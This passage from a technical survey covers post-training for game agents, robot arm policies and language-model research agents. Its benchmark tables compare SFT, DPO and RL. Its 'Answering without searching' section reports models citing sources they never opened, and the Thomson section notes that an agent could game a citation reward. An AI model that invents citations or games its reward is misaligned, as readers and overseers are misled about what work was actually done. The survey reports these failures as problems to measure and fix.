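The internet has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they do not record which keys the player pressed. The researchers therefore recorded 1,962 hours of contractors playing, including their keypresses, and trained a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's result. The model identified 90.6 per cent of keypresses correctly, and the researchers used it to label about 70,000 hours of web video for pre-training.

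Human players did nothing in 35 per cent of frames, but early versions of the agent trained to imitate them often did nothing in more than 95 per cent. So Baker and colleagues removed the idle frames from the training data, and Jelley's team later did the same.

The researchers tried two datasets for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training on videos of the early game increased the number of crafting tables the agent made 2.5-fold, while training on recordings of contractors building houses increased it 213-fold. In preliminary RL runs, the house-building agent was ahead at first, but the early-game agent overtook it after about 800,000 attempts. Scores after SFT again predicted results after RL poorly.

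RL used a hand-written reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe and about 1.4 million attempts, roughly 150 times as many as in *Bleeding Edge*. An agent that began with random weights earned almost no reward. One that went straight from pre-training to RL learned to build furnaces but not to smelt iron. With early-game fine-tuning between pre-training and RL, the agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 per cent of attempts and a diamond one in 2.5 per cent. For human players given the same goal, the figures were 57 and 12 per cent.

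The KL penalty was essential here. Without it, the agent learned to collect only the four items it could already obtain before RL. The pre-training videos included players using furnaces, but the agent could not benefit from that knowledge until it had stone and iron. The researchers think that RL overwrote such skills while the agent was learning to gather wood, before the skills could earn a reward.

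The direction of the penalty also helps to protect rare skills. Preference training usually uses KL(new‖old), but Baker and colleagues used KL(old‖new). Suppose the old policy uses a furnace 1 per cent of the time and otherwise does something else, while the new policy uses it one time in a million. KL(new‖old) is then only about 0.01 and hardly grows if the action becomes rarer still, whereas KL(old‖new) is about 0.08 and keeps growing as the probability approaches zero. Baker and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight during training so that the agent could eventually move away from human habits.

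### Feedback from people

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to follow instructions and answer questions in a simulated playhouse. The agent first learned by imitating people. Annotators then watched its five-minute sessions one at a time and marked the moments when it made progress or a mistake, producing 5.1 million marks on 364,690 sessions. Comparing two sessions would have been difficult, because each could involve different rooms, requests and conversations.

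The reward model, which started from the imitation agent's weights, gives a score U to everything that has happened so far. If an annotator marked progress between two moments, training pushes the later score above the earlier one, using the same Bradley–Terry formula. The reward for each step is the change in score:

reward at step t = U(t + 1) − U(t)

These rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one. If the agent picks up a cup and then drops it, returning the score to its earlier level, the two actions earn nothing overall. The agent also gets a signal when it grasps the right object, whereas the *Bleeding Edge* agent received one score for the whole attempt.

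In live sessions, people judged the agent successful 89 per cent of the time, about 93 per cent of the human rate. Other agents, trained with programmed rewards on six simple tasks, did well on those tasks but poorly when people gave the instructions. This is good evidence that human feedback added something the programmed rewards lacked.

Abramson and colleagues then repeated the cycle for requests to build a tower. They collected feedback on 55,000 sessions, retrained the agent, collected 66,000 more sessions with the new agent and trained again. The second agent scored higher than people on a test of this task. These quantities suggest that the hour of labelling estimated for *Bleeding Edge* would achieve little with open-ended instructions. Another drawback of marking individual moments is that if people usually mark taking a block off a tower as a mistake, the agent may avoid removing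 blocks even when it must do so to rebuild the tower properly.

### Game agents in 2025 and 2026

Jelley's agent needed thousands of hours of recordings from the game it would play. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) pre-trained one agent on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, its success rate was up to 52 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. A small studio could therefore start from a shared model, although NitroGen was trained only by imitation.

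Google DeepMind's agent for 3D games, *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), comes closer to the full procedure. It starts from a Gemini language model, learns from recordings of human play mixed with ordinary Gemini training data, and is then trained with RL on tasks that a program can check. The starting model completed 3.2 per cent of the tasks in the training games. The finished agent roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to human performance.

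Human preferences shape the agent's training when it practises in a new game. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, one Gemini model proposed tasks and another scored videos of the agent from 0 to 100 against a rubric. The researchers had adjusted the rubric so that its scores agreed with human choices between pairs of attempts. The agent initially passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and after several rounds of practice it passed them all. The same model scored both the training and the test attempts, so part of this gain could reflect what that model happens to reward. However, an agent trained this way also got much further in the game when people gave it instructions, and built a shelter within an hour.

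Learning to play weakened the agent's general skills. It scored 8.4 per cent lower than the original Gemini model on coding, 15.4 per cent lower on mathematics and 19.5 per cent lower on science. *SIMA 2* describes these losses as minor, but all three would count as moderate forgetting on CapTrack's scale.

Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced preferences with programmed scores in *Player-1*. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on 16.4 hours of human play from 172 games, then applied RL in sixteen small games built for the purpose. The programs varied the appearance, camera, layout and controls so that the agents could not rely on the details of one game. The table gives success rates on 300 Minecraft tasks, which were not part of the RL training.

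| Model and tasks | Starting model (%) | After SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, all tasks | 9.2 | 10.5 | 38.3 |
| Combat | 11.8 | 12.5 | 52.3 |
| Harvesting | 4.1 | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| 35 billion parameters, all tasks | 7.8 | 23.4 | 41.0 |
| Combat | 8.7 | 30.3 | 55.6 |
| Harvesting | 6.0 | 9.5 | 12.0 |

RL nearly closed the large gap that SFT had left between the two models. It helped mostly in combat, and seven of the sixteen training games involved combat or aiming. Skills seem to carry over to a new game mainly when the training games required similar ones.

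Another approach also uses preferences but does not change the policy's weights. Some agents convert an instruction into a list of numbers, called a goal embedding, that guides the policy. In *Preference Goal Tuning*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) adjust only these numbers. They let a Minecraft agent attempt a task up to a few hundred times, pair its best attempts with its worst, and apply the trajectory form of DPO. Across 17 tasks, average performance rose by 72.0 per cent for one agent and 81.6 per cent for another, in relative terms. In unfamiliar worlds, the method did 13.4 per cent better than fine-tuning the whole policy.

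Imitating only the best attempts often failed in these experiments. On one task it lowered the score from 42.0 to 18.2, while DPO, which also learns from the worst attempts, raised it to 57.2. Preference fine-tuning may have worked in *Bleeding Edge* because the best attempts all had the same obvious destination. A developer with a less clear-cut task should probably test preference fine-tuning against DPO.

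None of these methods directly teaches an action that the agent never tries. *Apprentice* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) teaches such actions with an expert program written for each of nine browser games. The program reads the game's internal state and chooses a good action. It first supplies demonstrations for SFT. The agent then plays for itself while the program corrects it, as in DAgger. The program also scores other actions the agent might have taken, which provides a reward for RL at every step.

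With this training, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 57.8 per cent of attempts across 45 tasks, 39.7 percentage points more than the best open general model in the comparison. An expert program of this kind could have shown the *Bleeding Edge* agent how to reach the right pad from a right-hand start, so the agent would not have had to get there by chance first. But someone has to write a new program for each game, and most commercial games do not give outside software access to their internal state.

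## Post-training robot policies

Training a robot arm is harder than training a game agent because the actions are continuous movements instead of button presses, and because practice is slow and can break things. The usual starting model is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate" and outputs movements. Developers typically make one by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it to imitate recordings of robots doing tasks.

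### From images to movement

A typical action consists of seven numbers. Three specify how the gripper moves, three how it rotates and one how far it opens. Many models output several actions at once, called a chunk, before processing a new camera image.

A language model can output these numbers as tokens. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, represents the possible movements with a small set of action tokens. This loses some precision, because a token that covers movements of 1.0 to 1.2 cm cannot distinguish 1.05 from 1.15. A newer scheme, FAST, describes a whole chunk as a combination of slow and fast waves, rounds their sizes and compresses the result into tokens.

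A *flow-based head* is a separate network, attached to the language model, that produces actions without using tokens. It starts from random numbers and moves them in small steps towards a suitable action. Suppose an expert moved the gripper 2 cm and the random starting value is −1. In training, the head might be given the halfway point, 0.5, along with the camera image and the instruction. It learns to predict −3, the random value minus the expert's. If the head starts at −1 when the robot runs, it subtracts the predicted difference a little at a time and ends at about 2.

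DPO and RL both require the probability of an action under the model. If the model outputs actions as tokens, developers can calculate this probability as they do for text. With a flow-based head, the probability of a movement depends on how much the network stretches or squeezes the random starting values at each step. Calculating the exact probability is slow, so researchers use substitutes.

### Learning from pairs of attempts

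*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied the trajectory form of DPO to OpenVLA. The robot attempts each task many times, a scoring system ranks the attempts, and the policy is trained on pairs that match the best attempts with the worst. The robot then makes new attempts with the updated policy, and the cycle repeats.

The method compares attempts without a human judge, using a score that combines whether the attempt succeeded, the probability the model itself assigns to it, and how well it went at each stage. To measure the stages, a vision-language model divides the task into them and marks important points in the image, such as the handle of a cup. A language model then writes a formula for the penalty at each stage, for example the distance between the gripper and the handle.

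The stage score is the product of e^(−cost) over all stages. Zhang and colleagues chose a product because a bad early stage usually spoils the later ones. But this product depends only on the total cost, so it gives early mistakes no extra weight. Costs of 0.5 and then 0.2 give the same score as 0.2 and then 0.5.

The ranking still helped. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates common real-robot set-ups, ranking attempts by the full score gave a success rate of 43.1 per cent, compared with 34.6 per cent from pairing any successful attempt with any failed one.

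For the stage-by-stage comparisons in STARE-VLA, Xu and colleagues use a simulator to determine which attempts succeeded and geometric rules to mark the stages. For example, grasping begins when the gripper touches the object, and transport when the object has risen slightly off the table. The DPO loss also includes a penalty for each stage, such as the average distance to the target.

The cost is meant to focus training on the stages where two attempts differ most, but the published formula seems to do the opposite. It adds the successful attempt's cost advantage to the DPO margin, and a larger margin means a smaller update. At the start of training, a stage with no cost difference has a weight of 0.5 (before multiplying by β). If the cost difference adds 1 to the scaled margin, the weight drops to 0.27. The code may differ from the formula, or the gains may come mainly from comparing the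 stages separately.

*NORA-1.5* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) ranks short chunks of movement without carrying them out. One part of the score comes from a *world model*, a network that predicts what the camera will see after a movement. The closer the prediction is to an image of the goal, the higher the score. The other part, with half the weight, measures how close the movement is to what a human operator did in the same situation. The two parts are meant to correct each other, because the world model is noisy and the operator's movement is often only one of several good ones.

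NORA-1.5 has a flow-based head, so its version of DPO uses the head's prediction errors in place of log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the error on the preferred movement from 0.50 to 0.40 and raises the error on the rejected one from 0.50 to 0.60. The margin is then 0.20 and, with β = 5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. As in ordinary DPO, the loss can also fall when the model gets worse at both movements, as long as the error on the rejected one rises more.

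On one set of SimplerEnv tasks, this method raised the success rate from 77.9 per cent after SFT to 82.8 per cent. Using only closeness to the operator's movements gave 81.2 per cent, while using the world model's comparison with the final goal lowered success to 76.4 per cent. On LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, success rose only from 94.5 to 95.0 per cent.

### Reinforcement learning in simulation

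Several groups applied RL to VLAs in 2025. SimpleVLA-RL used GRPO, and Xu and colleagues credit it with better results on long tasks and in unfamiliar situations. Xu and colleagues' own experiments compare training on preferences with RL on the same two starting models, OpenVLA and π0.5, the latter from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The table gives success rates in per cent on SimplerEnv and on four tasks from another simulator, ManiSkill3.

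| Training | OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | π0.5, SimplerEnv | OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | π0.5, ManiSkill3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.7 | 57.1 | 15.0 | 25.6 |
| GRAPE | 43.9 | 53.6 | 18.0 | 22.6 |
| SFT, stage preferences | 51.6 | 60.5 | 20.8 | 27.7 |
| Earlier RL methods | 92.5 | 79.6 | 70.5 | 80.1 |
| SFT, RL with stage rewards | 94.6 | 84.5 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| SFT, stage preferences, RL with stage rewards | 98.0 | 91.5 | 96.4 | 89.9 |

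RL helped far more than preference training did, but it also had much more experience to learn from. On ManiSkill3, preference training used 50 pairs per task, while RL ran for 600,000 steps. On SimplerEnv, the same number of steps amounts to 10,000 full-length attempts. The SimplerEnv pairs also came from a different robot model, Octo, which may make different mistakes from OpenVLA. The researchers picked the best checkpoint using the test benchmarks, so all the trained models' scores are probably somewhat too high.

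Stage rewards give the robot credit for progress, much as the playhouse agent's rewards did, but a program rather than a person measures the progress. They helped most on precise tasks. OpenVLA's success rate at lifting a peg and standing it upright rose from 32.0 per cent with an earlier RL method to 89.7 per cent with stage rewards. The two methods performed almost equally well at pushing a cube, which was already easy.

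### Learning from a robot's own experience

A real robot cannot easily make 10,000 attempts at every task, so it needs to learn as much as possible from each one. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) uses RECAP, a method that learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections.

*ExToken* (2026), a later paper on robot RL, explains the steps. A network trained on recorded attempts estimates each action's advantage, or how much the action improved the robot's prospects. The policy then learns to imitate all the actions, with an extra input that marks each one as good or bad. When the robot runs, the developer sets this input to "good".

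RECAP would mark picking up a sleeve as a good action if it raised a robot's chance of folding a shirt from 60 to 75 per cent. The action can keep that mark even if the robot later drops the shirt, so a failed attempt can still supply useful examples. This is an advantage over copying only the best attempts, as in Jelley and colleagues' preference fine-tuning. RECAP also does not need exact action probabilities, because it trains the policy by imitation.

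A developer can also strengthen the effect of the "good" input while the robot is operating. The *π∗0.6* paper warns that strengthening it too much pushes the robot's movements to their extremes and makes them aggressive.

### Practising inside a learned simulator

Another way to save time on the robot is to have the policy practise in a video model's predictions, without moving the real robot. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet, a model that takes a camera image and 20 actions and generates the next 20 frames. The policy uses the last frame to choose more actions, Prophet continues the video, and this repeats until the attempt ends.

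A general vision-language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, based on 20 frames. It does this five times, and the majority verdict is used. GRPO then compares attempts within groups of eight. The preferences therefore come from the vision-language model's interpretation of a written description of success.

To get probabilities from the flow-based head, the researchers add a little random noise at each step. Each step then follows a normal distribution, and the log-probabilities of the steps add up to the log-probability of the whole action. Steps with less noise produce larger updates, about five times larger for a fifth of the noise, so the researchers give them less weight to balance the steps' influence.

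Prophet was trained on real robot recordings, but training policies in it also improved their results in SimplerEnv, which looks different from those recordings. The π0.5 policy's success rate rose from 38.9 to 51.0 per cent, and a 0.5-billion-parameter policy's rose from 23.3 to 41.0. In a separate test, repeatedly training π0.5 on the carrot scenes where it still did badly raised its success rate from 29.2 per cent to 43.0, 45.8 and then 54.2.

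A learned simulator can also pick up patterns from its training data that do not hold in the robot's task. In Prophet's training recordings, the robot's operators sometimes moved an object partway through an attempt, and Prophet occasionally generates similar adjustments. Zhang, Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reproduces its data faithfully. But a policy trained in the simulator could learn to depend on such adjustments, which will not happen when the robot works on its own.

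### Why better reasoning may not improve movement

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested in *RoboAlign* whether a language model that reasons better about physical tasks makes a better base for a VLA. They took several models derived from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, froze each one, attached a new action head and trained only the head on robot data. RoboBrain 2.0 scored best on questions about physical tasks but produced the worst robot policy.

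In a more controlled test, training the Qwen model on 1.88 million examples of image and language tasks raised the resulting policy's success rate on LIBERO from 73.9 to 79.6 per cent. On CALVIN, a benchmark where the robot has to follow five instructions in a row, the share of complete sequences fell from 18.1 to 15.3 per cent. Training on actions alone raised the LIBERO score more, to 81.5 per cent, but cut complete CALVIN sequences to 3.2 per cent.

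RoboAlign combines the two kinds of data in SFT and then uses GRPO to reward reasoning that leads to the right action. The model writes its reasoning and then a sequence of action tokens, which a program compares with the human operator's. The accuracy score is the fraction of tokens that match before the first mismatch, so if the first six of ten match and the seventh doesn't, the score is 0.6. Averaging this with a score of 1 for the correct format gives a reward of 0.8.

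This stage used only 12,800 examples but raised the LIBERO average from 78.7 to 86.8 per cent and completed CALVIN sequences from 12.2 to 22.2. Rewarding the model instead for naming the right action in words raised the LIBERO average to 83.6 but lowered success on the longest tasks from 65.6 to 58.2.

Post-training that improves a model's answers can leave the robot's actions unchanged or make them worse. A developer who wants a better robot should probably score its movements directly, even when trying to improve the model's reasoning.

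### Results on real robots

Four of the studies also tested their methods on physical robot arms. The table compares success rates with and without the extra training stage. The robots and tasks differ between rows, so only the two figures within each row are comparable.

| Study | Extra training | SFT alone (%) | With extra training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GRAPE | Ranked attempts | 32.3 | 50.3 |
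| Hung and colleagues, NORA-1.5 | World model and operator's movements | 56.9 | 70.0 |
| Kim and colleagues, RoboAlign | RL on the language model | 55.2 | 66.7 |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues, π0.5 | RL in Prophet | 52.1 | 82.1 |

The GRAPE result covers 30 tasks, many with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or instructions. Comparing whole attempts added 11 points over DPO on individual steps, which reached 39.3 per cent on the same tasks.

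The real-robot version of NORA-1.5 used action tokens because the flow-based head did worse with so little training data. This version had only 50,000 frames, compared with 4 million for SimplerEnv. Post-training brought 17 more successes in 130 attempts. This gain depended on the world model, which compared each predicted image with the next step of the demonstration instead of the final goal. Scoring actions only by their closeness to the operator's movements brought almost no improvement, although it had accounted for most of the gain in simulation.

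In RoboAlign's real-robot tests, the RL stage added 11.5 points over SFT, and this gain came from two of the four tasks. Kim and colleagues report an improvement of 106.6 per cent, but that is relative to the untrained Qwen model, which scored 32.3 per cent.

Practice in Prophet produced the largest gain, and two other policies improved by 25 and 28 points. One of the four tasks was to pull a tissue from a box, which ordinary physics simulators handle badly because tissue is so soft. On another, the robot learned to pick up a bowl from the right, although every demonstration approached from the left. The SFT policy had rarely tried the right side, but RL made this common because it worked. In *Bleeding Edge*, RL struggled when successes from some starting points were this rare, but a learned simulator makes it easy to try many more times. The researchers trained a separate policy for each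 task and kept the camera fixed, so these results are weak evidence for how well the method would work on a robot that has to move between rooms or jobs.

### Smoothness and safety

Robots also need to avoid collisions and sudden movements, and rewarding success alone can make both worse. *SmoothVLA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, in simulated LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA's average jerk was 0.374 after SFT and 0.402 after RL. The RL policy often hesitated and shook near the object it was trying to grasp.

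SmoothVLA adds smoothness to the GRPO reward:

reward = success × (1 − 0.2 × average jerk)

Success is scored as 1 or 0, and a program calculates the jerk from the robot's motion, so nobody has to judge which movement looks better. A successful attempt with a jerk of 0.40 receives a reward of 0.92, and one with a jerk of 0.30 receives 0.94. This difference matters most when every attempt in a group succeeds. A reward for success alone would then give no training signal, but GRPO scales the gap between 0.92 and 0.94 into a full-sized one.

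The resulting movements were 13.8 per cent smoother than with standard RL. Success on the original tasks rose from 84.5 to 85.6 per cent, and average success under changed wording, lighting, backgrounds and layouts rose from 39.2 to 46.2 per cent. But every failed attempt earns zero, however violently the arm moves, so the reward does not directly encourage gentler movement in attempts that fail.

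GRAPE can train a robot policy for different aims by changing the cost functions used to rank the policy's attempts. Zhang and colleagues trained separate versions for completing the task, finishing quickly and avoiding collisions, and tested them on a real robot.

| Version | Collision rate (%) | Average steps | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 53.3 | 142 | 34.6 |
| Task completion | 38.6 | 132 | 58.5 |
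| Speed | 58.5 | 126 | 51.7 |
| Safety | 29.8 | 146 | 54.3 |

The safety version collided much less often than the SFT model, but the version trained only to complete the task achieved more than half of that reduction, because a more competent robot hits fewer things. Training for safety as well lowered the collision rate by about nine more percentage points and the success rate by four. Training for speed made collisions slightly more common than after SFT. Even the safety version had a collision rate of almost 30 per cent, which would be far too high for most work near people.

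With a fixed penalty for unsafe actions, a robot can learn to take them when they improve its chance of success enough to outweigh the penalty. Constrained RL, which the 2025 SafeVLA project applied to simulated household robots, instead limits the average amount of unsafe behaviour and maximises success within that limit. Training raises the penalty for unsafe actions while the robot is over the limit and lowers it once the robot is under. The developer has to choose an acceptable limit and write a program that detects unsafe actions. Because the limit applies to an average, the robot can stay within it and still have an occasional serious accident.

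## Tuning language-model agents to tools, tasks and objectives

A language model can operate software by writing text, so unlike a robot policy, it needs no new kind of output to act. The developer describes the available tools in the prompt and runs a program alongside the model. When the model writes a search request in the required format, the program carries out the search and adds the results to the text. The model then continues from there with another request or a final answer. Many agents use a version of this loop called ReAct, in which the model writes reasoning before each request.

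Suppose the buyer's question goes to an agent that can search a database of case law. One run might look like this:

| Part of the run | Source | Trained? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool descriptions and question | Developer and buyer | No |
| Reasoning and a search for cases on notice clauses | Model | Yes |
| List of three cases | Database | No |
| Request to open one case | Model | Yes |
| Text of the judgment | Database | No |
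| Final advice | Model | Yes |

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, write the loss for imitating such a run as:

loss = −Σ m × log π(token | all earlier text)

Here m is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for everything else. The judgment still influences training because the model's later tokens depend on it.

### Learning from failed attempts

Song and colleagues' method, ETO, starts with SFT on expert runs. The agent then attempts each training task once, and the developer pairs its run with the expert's whenever the two earned different rewards. The developer then trains the agent on these pairs with DPO, and can repeat the cycle.

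ETO was tested on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in three text environments: a simulated online shop (WebShop), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household chores (ALFWorld). The table gives average rewards out of 100. The last two columns cover kinds of task that were not in the training data.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no agent training | 17.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
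| GPT-4, no agent training | 63.2 | 64.4 | 38.1 |
| SFT | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT, including the agent's own successes | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| SFT and RL (PPO) | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| SFT and ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained model. Adding the agent's own successful runs to the SFT data made little difference, so ETO's further gain probably came from its use of failed runs. RL cut the ALFWorld score by more than half, which Song and colleagues attribute to unstable training with only a right-or-wrong reward at the end.

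ETO compares whole runs, so it leaves the problem of credit assignment unsolved.

### Reinforcement learning over many turns

*RAGEN* (2025) examined why reinforcement learning on language-model agents often collapses. An agent that finds one successful line of reasoning tends to repeat it, until its attempts are so similar that it can learn little from comparing them. Training was more stable when it used mainly tasks where the agent's attempts earned different rewards. Rewarding only the outcome did little to improve the agents' reasoning, and some settled on shallow strategies.

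*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which adds a second comparison to GRPO. As *State2State* (2026) explains, the algorithm looks for states that several attempts at the same task happened to reach, and compares the actions taken there:

advantage of an action = advantage of the whole run + ω × advantage within the shared state

The weight ω sets how much the local comparison counts. Suppose two of eight shopping attempts succeed. GRPO gives every action in those two attempts an advantage of +1.73 and every action in the other six −0.58. Four of the eight attempts reached the same page of search results. From there, two opened the right product and succeeded, and two opened the wrong one and failed. Among these four, the right click has an advantage of +1 and the wrong click −1. With ω = 1, the right click's total advantage is +2.73 and the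 wrong click's is −1.58, so the decisive click receives a larger update than the steps around it.

GiGPO needs no extra attempts. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model completed 14.8 per cent of ALFWorld tasks before training, 77.6 per cent after GRPO and 90.8 per cent after GiGPO. On WebShop, its success rates were 7.8, 66.1 and 72.8 per cent. A GiGPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation reached 90.2 per cent on ALFWorld and 75.2 per cent on WebShop. These results are not directly comparable with ETO's, because Qwen2.5 is a stronger starting model.

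The method works only when attempts return to the same state. This happens often in a small online shop but rarely in a long legal investigation, where two agents seldom read the same documents in the same order. Thomson's developers solved this problem by restarting several models from one recorded state.

### Thomson's research agent

In the research system that Chen and colleagues built, a model fills four roles, each with its own prompt:

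- **Planner:** divides the question into topics, usually three to five, and later decides whether the evidence is sufficient.
- **Researcher:** searches for evidence on one topic, without access to the other researchers' findings.
- **Compaction:** shortens long documents while keeping relevant evidence and citations.
- **Reporter:** writes the final report from the findings and has no tools.

For Thomson's second preference stage, Chen and colleagues recorded complete runs, which typically include one or two planning steps, about 17 research steps and one report. They cut the runs at these steps, had several open-weight models write the next step from the same point, and used DPO to train Thomson to prefer the better continuation.

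Starting both continuations from the same recording isolates one decision, because only the next step differs. Two complete investigations of the buyer's question might differ in their plans, searches and documents, so it would be unclear which difference made one final report better. DPO uses the recording as the prompt, so it changes the probability of the next step without rewarding or penalising the earlier ones.

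The developers used three rules to pick the better continuation:

- For planning and research, they had no reliable automatic score, so they preferred the step written by whichever model was better at research overall.
- For compaction and reports, a judge model checked each claim against the sources. The highest-scoring version became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, and pairs less than 0.10 apart were dropped.
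- When the next step should have been a search, a program preferred a continuation that called a search tool to one that answered without searching.

One compaction pair concerns an English court document on McKenzie friends, people who help litigants who have no lawyer. The question was about Scotland, and both summaries stated that the document did not apply there. But the rejected summary also included a claim that courts let such helpers speak only in "exceptional circumstances" and a case citation, neither of which was in the document. The judge scored this summary 0.71 and the chosen one 0.94.

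The pairs isolate a decision but don't measure its consequences, because nobody continued each version to a finished report. A search with useless terms would satisfy the search rule, and the stronger model's plan will sometimes be the worse one. Letting the agent finish the report several times from each continuation would be a better test, but would take much more computation.

### Answering without searching

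The search rule targets a serious failure: a model with a full set of search tools can still answer a question from memory and link to sources it never opened. In one example, which used a question about Nordic leaders' views on the Arctic Council, the rejected continuation supplied quotations with Reuters links from memory, while the chosen one ran three searches.

Chen and colleagues measured how often this happened on the researcher's first turn, before it had any evidence.

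| Model | First turns with no tool call (%) |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.4 |
| Thomson after its first preference stage | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Thomson's starting model | 81.4 |

A typical answer of this kind cited seven different web addresses. A few might have been real ones the model had memorised, but it had not read any of the pages. A reader who saw only the finished report could easily mistake it for careful research.

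Earlier training had already cut Thomson's rate from 81.4 to 14.0 per cent before the second stage, which was designed to fix the problem. The comparison does not include Thomson after that stage, so it does not measure how much the new pairs helped. The second stage was also deliberately gentle, with 67 updates against 382 in the first, a lower learning rate and a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model.

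### Rewarding the whole investigation

The model was then trained with RL in two stages. In the first, it worked on short tasks, including some that continued from recorded decision points, and received rewards for its own attempts. In the second, it carried out whole investigations.

The four-role system made the second stage difficult. A score for the final report does not show whether the planner or a researcher deserves the credit. GRPO-style methods also compare several attempts at the same prompt, but each role's prompt depends on what happened earlier. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a single agent that plans, searches and writes in one continuous text. All the tokens it writes in a run share one advantage. They acknowledge that this does not solve credit assignment between individual actions.

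They used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits updates for a whole answer instead of for each token. If every token in a 1,000-token answer became 1 per cent more likely, the answer would become about 21,000 times as likely. GSPO applies its limit to the 1,000th root of that ratio, which is 1.01.

The reward for factual accuracy scores each claim: 1 if the cited source supports it, 0.5 if the source partly supports it, 0.1 if there is no citation, 0.05 if the source is irrelevant and 0 if the source contradicts it. A report with seven supported claims, one partly supported, one uncited and one contradicted would score 0.76. A second check gives full credit to a claim without its own support if it follows from claims that have already passed.

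An agent could game the citation reward by repeatedly citing one safe source, so the reward also measures variety. The variety score is the number of different sources divided by the sum of the square roots of each source's citation count. Citing one source four times scores 0.5, and citing four different sources once each scores 1.

During the first RL stage of the smaller Thomson model, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 47 to 65 per cent, while uncited claims fell from 13 to about 1 per cent. Reducing uncited claims was probably easier to learn, since the model only had to attach a citation. Contradicted claims remained about as common, even though the model cited more of its claims.

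Chen and colleagues tested the model on 45 questions before and after training it on whole investigations. They ran the tests in the original four-role system, so the skills the model had learned in the single-agent version had to carry over.

| Quality | Before | After | Questions won before / tied / won after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.624 | 0.803 | 15 / 0 / 30 |
| Completeness | 0.705 | 0.786 | 17 / 5 / 23 |
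| Relevance | 0.804 | 0.825 | 24 / 0 / 21 |
| Coherence | 0.990 | 0.992 | 20 / 5 / 20 |
| Conciseness | 0.480 | 0.453 | 11 / 26 / 8 |
| Understandability | 0.667 | 0.671 | 9 / 25 / 11 |

The gain in factual accuracy is large, although the test resembles the reward used in training. The other improvements are less certain. Average relevance rose, for example, but the earlier model won on more questions.

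Whole-investigation RL, including its judge models, used about 35 per cent of the total computation for the large Thomson model, while the second preference stage used less than 1 per cent.

Thomson's complete training, including the earlier stages, improved both model sizes on general agent tasks, a category that combines professional assignments with simulated customer service.

| Task | Large: starting model → Thomson | Small: starting model → Thomson |
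|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 87.3 → 88.9 | 82.0 → 85.0 |
| Tax research | 78.7 → 82.4 | 68.0 → 78.6 |
| News research | 77.2 → 80.9 | 73.0 → 74.2 |
| Harvey's legal agent tasks | 70.6 → 85.7 | 69.5 → 73.4 |
| General agent tasks | 85.5 → 89.1 | 80.3 → 85.8 |

The small model was trained without the second preference stage and still improved on every row, so a developer with a limited budget might reasonably try going straight to RL. The gains did not extend to software work, where the small model's coding score fell from 39.8 to 37.4, a smaller drop than the large model's.

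### When a model knows the right action but takes another

A research report must balance many qualities, so simpler tasks make it easier to test whether a model can be tuned to an objective the developer states outright. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, told Google's Gemma 2 models to earn as much as possible by pressing buttons. Each button's payout varied randomly around its own average, and the model had 50 presses. To do well, it had to try enough buttons to find a good one and then keep pressing it.

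The models stopped trying new buttons too soon. With ten buttons available, the 27-billion-parameter model tried 6.5 on average, and the two-billion-parameter model tried four. They usually settled on the best button they had found in the first ten presses.

A standard algorithm for this problem, called UCB, gives each button a bonus for uncertainty. A common version scores a button as:

average payout + √(2 × log(total presses) / presses of this button)

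After 20 presses in total, a button with an average reward of 0.5 over ten presses scores 1.27. A button with an average reward of 0.3 over two presses scores 2.03, so the algorithm presses the second button again.

Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It worked out the right button 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. More often (58 per cent, or 64 according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. A clear objective and a correct method in the prompt were therefore not enough to make the model reliably choose the right button.

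After 30,000 updates of RL on the payouts, the smallest model tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons and came closer to earning what it would have by always pressing the best one. Adding a reward of 1 during training for each new button it tried raised the share it tried from about 50 to 70 per cent. This extra reward also improved the payout, which was the real objective.

Imitation worked even better. SFT on 32,000 runs of the UCB algorithm produced a model that performed about as well as the algorithm, but this approach requires an existing expert to imitate.

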